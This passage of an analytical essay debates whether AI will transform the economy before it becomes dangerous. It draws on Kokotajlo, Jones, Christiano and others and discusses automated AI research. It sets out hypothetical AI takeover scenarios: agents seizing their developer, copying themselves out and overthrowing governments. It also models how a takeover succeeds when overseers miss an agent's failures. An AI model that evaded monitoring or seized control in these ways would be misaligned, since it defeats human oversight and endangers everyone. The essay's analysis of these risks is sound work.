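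That last detail is less striking than it sounds, because reasoning alone still covers 40% of the job when tasks are weighted by their importance scores, compared with 43% in the simple count. Some labels are also debatable. For instance, planning and directing studies is labeled as needing more than reasoning, although much of it happens at a desk. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those needing only reasoning, those needing complex computer use and those needing physical presence. They report that much of the work involved physical tasks or the ability to complete long, complicated projects. This is a rough check because a language model chose the labels, but the general point is hard to dispute for laboratory science.

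They conclude that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already be able to do a large share of ordinary jobs. They expect AI's effects to be *diffuse*, meaning spread across many industries, and *salient*, meaning obvious to most people. Several waves of automation would displace workers and change public opinion before AI brought explosive growth or rapid medical progress. (They also doubt that AI could speed up its own development very far without more computing power.)

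The reasoning is sound if ordinary jobs need only some of the abilities that research needs, but the gap between automating ordinary jobs and automating research may be short. Suppose there are ten abilities, each of which AI acquires at a random time over twenty years. A research job needs all ten, and an ordinary job needs three of them. On average, AI can do the ordinary job after 15 years and the research job after about 18. In three cases out of ten, the last ability AI acquires is one that both jobs need, so it becomes able to do both at the same time. If AI acquires the abilities over four years instead of twenty, the average gap shrinks to about eight months. Most firms would hardly have begun to adopt the technology by then, so the waves of automation would not have had time to happen.

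### Do mathematics and coding break the predicted order?

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and became much better at writing software. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that AI can often complete enormous software engineering projects when the results are easy to check. This looks like the order that Erdil and Barnett rejected, in which AI automates science first and everything else later.

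It contradicts them less than it seems to, because they named coding and proving theorems among the tasks that need only abstract reasoning, and said that such tasks seemed the most suitable for existing models. AI would refute them if it did a researcher's whole job while it still couldn't do most ordinary jobs. Proving a theorem, even a famous one, is only part of a mathematician's job, and a medical scientist's work with tissue samples doesn't involve it at all.

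AI research is a harder case for Erdil and Barnett, who expect AI to automate common jobs such as shop work before science. Shop work needs a body, but people do most AI research on computers, without microscopes or toxic materials. AI could therefore take over AI research before shop work, even if the research takes more abilities overall. Redwood Research adds that AI progress speeds up as AI becomes more useful for AI research, so success in this field could bring forward the automation of other work.

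Erdil and Barnett could reply that much AI research is hard to check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but a researcher may need months and many chips to find out whether an idea was worth trying. That is a fair point about whole jobs, but the events of 2026 still weaken their argument considerably when it is applied to AI research. The argument remains mostly intact for medicine and other laboratory sciences.

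The argument is also about jobs, but an agent might be dangerous without all the abilities that a job requires. It could cause a catastrophe by breaking into computer systems and persuading people to help it, even if it couldn't run a laboratory. Erdil and Barnett's order puts broad economic automation before dangerous agents only if such agents need roughly as many abilities as a researcher. They give good reasons to think research requires a great many abilities, but say much less about what a takeover requires.

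### Power through deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI system's abilities matter less than what people let it do. Their main statement of this view is the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI isn't like a separate species with a will of its own. A normal technology can still be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

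*AI as Normal Technology* starts by separating three stages, which Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with law firms. Building a better language model is *invention*, turning it into a legal research tool is *innovation*, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is *diffusion*. According to the paper, most progress in generative AI so far has been invention. In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

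Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that diffusion in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators can change only so fast. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. A growing share of people's work would consist of working with AI and controlling it.

If AI systems gain power only when people give it to them, AI can't become dangerous on a large scale without first becoming common. For example, an AI system might be able to prescribe drugs better than any doctor, but it would have no power over patients until a hospital connected it to the pharmacy. A cautious hospital would start with one ward, audit the prescriptions and disconnect the system if it made bad mistakes. For the system to have power over a whole country's medicine, thousands of hospitals would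 have to make the same decision, and by then its effects would show up in health statistics.

This would be a much more gradual version of economy-first than Christiano's. A change spread over decades might never double output in four years, or even push growth above 5%.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. That is true, though Narayanan and Kapoor also explain the slowness by arguing that institutions limit the pace. A more serious objection is that an agent might take power that nobody gave it. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people little chance of controlling it. Such an agent could be dangerous before any institution had adopted it.

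Narayanan and Kapoor propose auditing and monitoring to keep control, and *resilience* where control fails. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes resilience as adapting quickly to unforeseeable effects instead of trying to predict or prevent every harm. Such measures could contain many attacks. An agent that stole money or computing power would still face banks, security teams and police, some with AI systems of their own. But resilience depends on people being able to recover and try again, so it offers little protection against an agent that could stop them from recovering. We can't tell from the argument from deployment whether anyone will build such an agent, because that is a question about capability.

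Deployment could also lead to danger without any break-in. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most decisions from a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what people would then do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would supervise. That is reassuring if the chief executive can still understand and reverse the decisions, but much less so if the job has become like that of the manager who approves 300 changes a day. In that case, the economy would have changed first, and the companies that changed it would have given AI the power themselves.

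## Why might AI become dangerous before the economy changes?

In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that AI might become dangerous without first changing the economy, because the abilities that would let it take control may not be the ones that would speed up growth. Each economy-first argument depends on an earlier economic change: companies profit from weaker systems, machines take over ordinary jobs, or thousands of institutions let AI make decisions.

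### Two sets of abilities, two delays

Kokotajlo argues that both faster economic growth and the point of no return would result from advances in AI. He considers fusion power, space mining and 3D printing, but thinks nothing other than AI is likely to speed up the world economy within twenty years. Faster growth and the point of no return would each follow from a different set of AI abilities, after a different delay.

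As in the table of invented dates near the start, AI can become dangerous before it changes the economy even if the dangerous abilities arrive after the profitable ones, because they can take less time to have an effect. A forecaster can therefore agree with Christiano that weaker, profitable AI will exist first and still expect a catastrophe before the economic boom.

Kokotajlo argues that uncertainty favors his view. It does support his claim that faster growth and the point of no return probably won't coincide, but it doesn't by itself show that danger will come first. He accepts this, and says that growth could easily speed up years before the point of no return. Someone who knew nothing about either date should give danger a 50% chance of coming first.

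Danger is more likely to come before faster economic growth if there are several routes to it, because only one of them has to come early. If there were three independent routes, each as likely as faster growth to come early, growth would come first only one time in four. Real routes overlap a good deal, since a system capable of one would often be capable of another, so on these assumptions danger would come first between half and three-quarters of the time.

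### Routes that bypass the economy

Kokotajlo's main route is a political or military takeover by an AI agent. He gives three reasons why this might happen before growth speeds up:

- The skills needed for politics or war might turn out to be easier for AI than the skills needed to speed up a whole economy. AI has surprised people before by learning "hard" skills before "easy" ones.
- A takeover might need only one system, however expensive, while automating millions of jobs requires AI that is cheaper than people.
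- A takeover might be quicker. Faster growth requires companies to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

Kokotajlo argues that an agent only has to neutralise the people who would stop it, because it then benefits from delay. It might therefore not have to win a war. If its developers used a faulty safety method, for example, the agent could support the officials who already believe the method works.

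This route looks harder for the agent in Kokotajlo's example than it did in 2020, though perhaps not by much. Kokotajlo then described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers who liked to write blog posts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. But Christiano admits that few people share his view that companies should pause some of their research.

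An AI system could be dangerous but so expensive to run that it has almost no effect on employment. Kokotajlo imagines a system that costs $1 million a day and acts as the power behind a political faction. That is $365 million a year, which a government or a large company could afford. Replacing a million workers with a million such systems would cost $365 trillion a year, about three times world output.

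However, Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis found that the price of AI had fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to the abstract of their study given in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*. After another fall of that size, the $1 million system would cost $1,000 a day, or about $42 an hour, which is close to the pay of the insurance clerk in the earlier example. So if high costs make AI dangerous before it automates the economy, that gap lasts only until the price falls far enough.

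AI might also become dangerous before the economy changes if governments in a cold war between superpowers kept most of the best AI research to themselves. Growth would stay low because nobody could buy the results. However, Christiano told Patel that if companies built very powerful AI and held it back, there is a good chance that someone would leak or steal either the systems or the methods for building them. A leak to other companies would bring the economic benefits sooner, but a rival government that stole the technology might also keep it to itself.

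Kokotajlo also includes cases in which people using narrow AI tools bring about the point of no return. For instance, a company that dismisses the risk might use its AI to win the public argument. These cases involve no general agent, so they don't support the view that dangerous general agents will come before broad automation.

### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was still on roughly the same trend as in antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth really picked up only around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks people outside Europe had mostly passed their own point of no return by 1700, about 150 years before the change was obvious in the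 growth figures.

Christiano once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, 150 years of change would take between 18 months and 15 years.

Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. The conquerors had farms, shipyards and armies at home, while an AI system would depend on the people it was trying to control for its electricity and chips. Disease also killed a large share of the people Cortés was fighting, so the speed of that conquest is weak evidence of what better technology can do by itself. The precedent supports the narrower point that control over much of the world can change hands while total output stays on trend.

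### Does 30% automation already include the danger?

Kokotajlo argues that growth speeds up only once machines take over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%. By then, he thinks, they may well be able to do enough of the tasks that a takeover requires. He is replying to the expectation that some extra growth will come first, which seems natural because there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe.

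Whether this objection holds depends on which 30% of abilities AI acquires first. Suppose a takeover needs five particular abilities. If AI acquired abilities in random order, the chance that all five were in the first 30% would be about 0.2% (0.3⁵). Even with ten separate routes to takeover, each needing five abilities, the chance that at least one was open would be only about 2%. Under these assumptions, the objection holds easily.

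But AI doesn't acquire abilities in random order. It tends to learn computer work early, and most of the abilities in takeover scenarios, such as hacking, persuasion and planning, can be used through a computer. If computer work is a third of all tasks and AI automates it first, then AI that can do 30% of all tasks can do 90% of computer work. The chance that it has all five abilities needed for a takeover is then 59% (0.9⁵), or 35% if a takeover needs ten. The reply is therefore fairly good for takeovers that need only computer skills, and poor for those that need physical skills.

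Weak links support Kokotajlo's argument, because automating 30% of tasks might not speed up growth very much. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, unlimited output of 30% of tasks raises total output by only 9% if displaced workers don't move to other tasks. Spread over ten years, that adds less than one percentage point to annual growth. If the workers do move, total output rises by 56%, or about 4.6% a year, which would be obvious.

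### Growth needs most links, harm needs one

Jones reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of weak links. In 2024 he thought that fast growth and existential risk might well go together, according to *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. By 2026 he thought they would arrive at different times.

In an interview published by McDowell (2026), Jones said he was at first relieved when his simulations showed that large economic gains would take decades, because he assumed that dangerous AI would be decades away as well. Then he realised that weak links delay the benefits but not the dangers. If machines make seventeen of a chain's twenty links infinitely strong, the other three still limit what it can carry, and breaking one of them is enough to make the chain useless. Jones says he is probably more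 worried than he was a year earlier.

Suppose the production function has twenty equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. If machines provide unlimited output of seventeen tasks and workers stay in their current tasks, total output rises by 61%. If an attack cuts one task to a tenth of its normal level, total output falls by 79%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain is much larger (output rises 6.7-fold) and the loss much smaller (31%).

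In a talk reported in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise GDP. An attacker doesn't face this delay, because an attacker can use the connections that banks and power companies have already set up between their systems.

Jones's examples are attacks on the electricity grid and the financial system, and the design of a deadly virus. He compares the virus with nuclear weapons, which have been manageable partly because so few people control them. If eight billion people each had a button that could cause a catastrophe, and one in a billion pressed it each year, there would be about eight catastrophes a year. Kokotajlo argues that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can speed up world growth.

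This is a good argument that AI could do serious harm before it does much for growth. It is a weaker argument about takeover. The published abstract of Jones's essay is about a "bad actor" who misuses AI to do "substantial harm", which is a danger from people with tools. People can also repair many broken links. If an attack on the grid cut output by 79% for two weeks, the country would lose about 3% of a year's output, which is as bad as a serious recession but leaves people in charge. (A pandemic would be different, because nobody can repair the deaths.)

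In his February 2026 slides, Jones treats agents that people can't control as a second kind of existential risk, which he calls "alien intelligence", and asks how people would react to a spaceship near Pluto on its way to Earth. But the weak-link arithmetic doesn't apply here, because an agent trying to take control has to do much more than break one link.

### A takeover is a chain too

Like the O-ring products described earlier, a takeover plan has steps that must go right. Jones's asymmetry therefore helps the people resisting the plan, because they may have to block only one of those steps.

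If a plan has twenty steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. At 95% per step, a five-step plan succeeds 77% of the time and a hundred-step plan less than 1% of the time. Nobody knows how many steps a real takeover would involve, so these figures only show how much the chance of success depends on the number of steps and the reliability of each one.

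They also assume that the agent gets one attempt at each step. An agent could often try again, as long as nobody had noticed the failure. In the table below, a failure that people notice ends the whole plan, while a failure they miss lets the agent repeat the step with the same chance of success. (If *q* is the success rate of one attempt and *d* is the chance that people notice a failure, the agent eventually completes the step with probability q ÷ (q + (1−q)d).)

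| Success rate per attempt | Plan succeeds if people notice every failure | If they notice half | If they notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 9% | 61% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

An agent can make up for a lot of incompetence if people rarely notice its failures. One that succeeds at 80% of its attempts and is rarely caught when it fails does better than one that succeeds at 95% but is caught every time it fails. Monitoring is therefore very valuable, and an agent could become dangerous because its operators stopped watching closely, even if its abilities hadn't improved.

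But successful steps can attract attention too. If each one has a 5% chance of alerting people, and an alert ends the plan, every figure in the table falls by almost two-thirds, and the best case drops from 98% to 35%. Some steps of a takeover, such as seizing control of a government, would be very hard to hide, so an agent couldn't rely on secrecy to the end.

When failures share a cause and cluster in a few situations, a long plan is more likely to work (up to 95% of the time here, instead of 36%), as with the chains of AI steps described earlier. But retrying is then of little use. An agent that fails because it misunderstands how officials make decisions will probably misunderstand them on the next attempt. The same applies to many copies of one model. If a hundred plans each have an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one works, but none will work if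 they all share a fatal flaw.

Human resistance also lowers an agent's success rate partway through a plan. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step of a 20-step plan. Halfway through, people become suspicious, change passwords, call the police and disconnect machines, so its chance of completing each remaining step falls to 80%. The whole plan's chance of success then falls from 82% to about 10%. An AI system's success rate on software tasks is a poor guide to this, because nobody is trying to stop it from completing those tasks. But a capable agent would try another method when one failed. With two independent ways to do each step, each working 80% of the time, it would complete the step 96% of the time.

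Firms can profit from less reliable AI than a takeover would need, which favours the economy-first view. In the twenty-step workflow described earlier, AI that fails at 10% of steps multiplies output per hour by 3.5, because a person checks the results and discards the failed attempts. Nobody outside the plan would check a takeover attempt and send the AI back to try again. If a single failed step ended the attempt, the same AI would complete a twenty-step takeover only 12% of the time.

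The deployment lag can still reverse the order. In the same example, failure rates halve every year, and by year 4 the takeover would succeed 36% of the time. If firms are three years behind the technology, in year 4 they are still using the AI of year 1, which adds nothing to output. Useful AI would have existed well before dangerous AI, but neither would be visible in the economic statistics.

### Who would run the power stations?

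One objection to the danger-first view is that AI systems need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people provide nearly all of these. An AI system that got rid of people would soon stop working unless machines could already run power stations, make chips and repair the equipment for both. By the time machines could do all that, much of the economy would be automated.

Kokotajlo accepts part of this. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he said he expected physical embodiment and infrastructure to become the main limit on AI's influence once there is AGI in data centres. Robots were still quite limited in late 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil predicted that in 2027 robots would do simple physical tasks at roughly human speed, such as folding laundry, which is much easier than repairing a turbine.

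The objection is strong against a takeover that begins by killing everyone. Suppose an AI system starts with 10,000 capable robots and can double their number every year. It needs about ten years to reach 10 million. If a tenth of its working chips fail each year and it can't make new ones, only 35% will still work by then. If the robots double every six months instead, it needs about five years, and 59% of the chips will still work. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the robots can find parts and power while they multiply, which is the hardest part of the problem.

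The argument that AI would need an automated economy before it could take over is much weaker if people keep working after the takeover. Workers might go on running the power stations because they didn't know who was in control, were being paid, or needed the electricity for their homes and hospitals. Conquered populations have usually kept working for similar reasons. The AI system would then still have a supply of chips and could automate the work gradually, so automation would only have to be achievable after the takeover.

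In an economy with weak links, AI systems' dependence on people would still give some bargaining power to those who do the essential tasks that machines can't. Engineers who refused to maintain data centres, for example, could do an AI system a lot of damage. But workers would have to recognise the threat and act together, and their position would weaken with each task that machines took over. The point of no return could come when people lost the ability to organise, years before machines could manage without them.

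Some agents wouldn't need to survive to achieve their goals. Kokotajlo mentions agents whose goals might be best served by destroying the world, for example because they want to minimise something and expect other systems to replace them. Such an agent could be dangerous even if industry were never automated, though this is a rather special case.

Even when some automation has to come before dangerous AI, it might not have to be broad. If power, chips and repair made up 5% of the economy and machines could do unlimited amounts of that work, output would rise by about 5% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (again assuming workers stay in their current jobs). A rise that small could be mistaken for a few years of strong growth. The true share is probably larger, because chip factories need chemicals, precision machines and transport, and each of those has its own suppliers.

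### Christiano's estimates in November 2026

Christiano, who made the best-known case that broad automation would come first, now thinks an AI takeover could happen very soon. In November 2026 he told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if nobody slows down. Constantin reports that a week earlier, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano called the risk of a takeover within three years high. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

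These figures are imprecise. "More like 10% than 1%" could mean 6%, and the chance of superintelligence assumes no slowdown, unlike the first takeover figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can, but this is a paraphrase and has no time limit.

Other forecasters differ less than one might expect. In the debate Patel published, Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, given that current AI systems mostly seem fairly nice. Very capable AI would therefore not necessarily lead to a takeover.

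*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the kind of takeover Christiano has in mind. In this scenario, a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built them and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the computer systems that run on the internet, and finally overthrow the government. The agents would use computers and networks that people had already built, so no stage requires AI to have automated much of the economy first. Human resistance would probably matter most at the last stage.

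One objection is that an AI system trained inside a data centre would have little experience of the outside world. It might be excellent at mathematics and software but bad at dealing with suspicious officials or broken equipment. Christiano answers that a superintelligent system would be good at learning from real-world experience, so it could fill gaps in its knowledge as it went along, much as a capable new employee does.

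That is plausible for skills the system can practise quickly and easily, such as writing to people and seeing how they respond. It is less convincing for rare events, because nobody can practise overthrowing a particular government many times, and each real attempt gives people a chance to notice. Learning from experience usually means making mistakes, so a system with a lot to learn would depend heavily on people missing its failures. Christiano doubts that people would notice every failure. He told Patel that methods for assessing risk are probably not mature enough to show when things are starting to go wrong.

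Constantin says he changed his mind partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are only indirect evidence about AI's abilities in politics or persuasion, where answers are much harder to check.

In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that a year of 10% world growth was very likely before any AI catastrophe. A takeover within twelve months would leave almost no time for such a year. He can hold both views if he thinks a quick takeover is less likely, but a risk near 10% is much too large to ignore when judging which comes first. Mowshowitz quotes him as worrying, in the short term, mainly that companies are automating AI development. If that goes more slowly than he fears, the rest of the economy has more time to change first.

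## What if AI research is automated first?

Companies could automate AI development, as Christiano worries, without automating much of the economy, because AI research is such a small part of it. Suppose the leading companies employ 20,000 researchers and engineers at $1 million a year each (invented figures). That comes to $20 billion, less than 0.1% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. If AI did all of this work for free and in unlimited amounts, the direct gain in national output would be about 0.1%, too little to notice. But AI might start to improve much faster, and dangerous agents could follow while most firms were still working out how to use the previous generation.

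AI companies have several reasons to automate AI research early, even though whole research jobs need many abilities. Their researchers are expensive, so AI that costs too much to replace a clerk could still pay for itself in a lab. Few regulations prevent this, and the companies already understand the work. Research also tolerates failure better than O-ring production, because a lab can try a hundred ideas and discard ninety-nine, as long as it can identify the good one.

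### How the loop works

A *software-only intelligence explosion* is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI software on a roughly fixed stock of computer chips. When automated researchers find a way to get more out of the chips, the same chips can run more or better automated researchers, which find the next improvement sooner.

But each improvement takes more work to find as laboratories use up the easy ones. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months because twice as many researchers are working on it. The third takes less than seven months, and ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take under four years. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, every one takes a year. If each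 needs 2.5 times as much, ten doublings take 33 years.

So the loop speeds up if each doubling of software needs less than twice as much research as the one before. In their Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett draw on estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find in several kinds of software. They think an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only thing that mattered.

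### Experiments need chips

Erdil and Barnett think AI research depends on computing power as well as effort, because researchers have to test their ideas. The computing power that AI companies use for experiments and the efficiency of their software have both been growing about three- to fourfold a year, faster than in any other software field that they looked at. That suggests experiments are important, but we can't tell from it how far more thought could make up for fewer experiments.

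For a rough figure they borrow an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At 0.7, they write, an explosion would fizzle out before software had become ten times as efficient. They don't show the calculation, but the production function from earlier gives a similar answer. If research effort (L) and experiments (E) have equal weight:

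Research speed = (0.5 × L^(−3/7) + 0.5 × E^(−3/7))^(−7/3)

The −3/7 is (0.7−1)/0.7. If the chips can run only as many experiments as before, E stays at 1. Research then becomes 2.4 times as fast with ten times the effort, 4.5 times as fast with a thousand times the effort, and only about 5 times as fast with unlimited effort.

The table below shows how this ceiling affects the loop. It lists how many months each doubling of software takes, first if only effort matters and then if the number of experiments is fixed.

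| Software efficiency at the start | Each doubling needs 1.25× the research: effort only | Same, experiments fixed | Each doubling needs 1.5× the research: effort only | Same, experiments fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 14.9 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 17.9 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 22.4 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 11.7 | 2.8 | 29.1 |

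With fixed experiments, progress in the 1.25 case speeds up a little until software is about eight times as efficient, then slows down. In the 1.5 case, progress slows down from the start. Without the limit, progress keeps accelerating in both cases.

### How firm is the ceiling?

Factories are not much like AI laboratories. Erdil and Barnett call their evidence low-quality and say they can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more, which would remove the ceiling. Their other evidence was that decades of better programming tools had never led to explosive scientific progress, but they wrote that in 2025, before coding agents could do most of a laboratory's programming.

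*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the elasticity is 1 and software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. A thousand times as much labour then makes research 45 times as fast, which is ten times the speedup at an elasticity of 0.7. But a fixed supply of chips still weakens the feedback loop. Doubling the number of researchers raises the speed by only 46%, so progress accelerates only if each doubling of software needs less than 1.46 times as much research as the last. Progress would therefore not accelerate in the table's 1.5 case under this model either.

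Better software might also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a company learns to train a given model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many tests of that size on the same chips, so E rises along with L. This helps a lot if small tests predict what will happen in the largest models, but much less if every promising idea needs a trial at full scale and full scale keeps growing.

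Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, some far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves"), this was much less than people in the industry had assumed. It suggests that better methods have achieved a lot. But McCandlish's figure leaves out the many experiments that come before a final training run.

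Even with the ceiling in place, the economy might get little time to adapt. In Davidson's best-known forecast, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them. Suppose half of AI progress comes from software and half from more chips. If software research went five times as fast, AI would progress three times as fast overall, and the three years would shrink to one. If software research went 2.4 times as fast, they would shrink to 21 months. Neither figure accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which would lengthen the gap. Erdil and Barnett have a good argument against a thousandfold explosion, but the order of events they predict could be wrong even without one.

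### What the loss curves show

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

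A software explosion would produce a curve like this, but so would other things. Before the bend, OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

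If gw is right, the curve is steep mostly because OpenAI is catching up, and it should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is finding the improvements, the curve should stay steep or get steeper. Nine months of data is too little to tell which explanation is right. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

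Loss also leaves out much of what matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026), but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Conversely, OpenAI's loss data show a sharp bend that the general indices don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

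Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. The last point on the curve is an unreleased model from November with a much lower loss and, according to 机器之心, clearly better general ability than the best Claude model on sale. So rapid improvement isn't limited to OpenAI's test sample. But a loss curve shows only how good the models were, not whether people or AI found the improvements.

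### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team tried to answer that question directly by working inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees, and studying internal data on models, chips, staff and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

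The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of a general ability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but says other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

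Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on Erdil and Barnett's objection, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

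If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards in three steps:

1. AI progress comes from both software and bigger training runs. If only software speeds up, it has to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the estimate is uncertain.
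2. Software progress comes from both labour and experiments. If they are equally important and the experiments don't increase, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, it might have to be around 10 times.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense means more than having ten times the staff. It is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well. However, in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) itself called a staff survey weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

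Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Research output doesn't rise in proportion to code, but every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which some of Kwa's colleagues dispute.

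### Was it AI, chips or a new kind of training?

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. METR was confident that larger training runs didn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out extra chips for experiments, which a company has good reason to buy when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. In the labour^0.55 model, labour must become 3.5 times as productive to double progress without extra chips. If the company also doubles its chips for experiments, labour productivity only has to double, which would have raised progress by 46% on its own. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

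This is partly a matter of how we assign credit, since the company might not have bought the chips if AI hadn't made them more useful. But the distinction is crucial for a software-only explosion, which by definition happens on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Any speed-up that came from buying more chips is weak evidence of what would happen when the supply ran short.

In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation for why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet.

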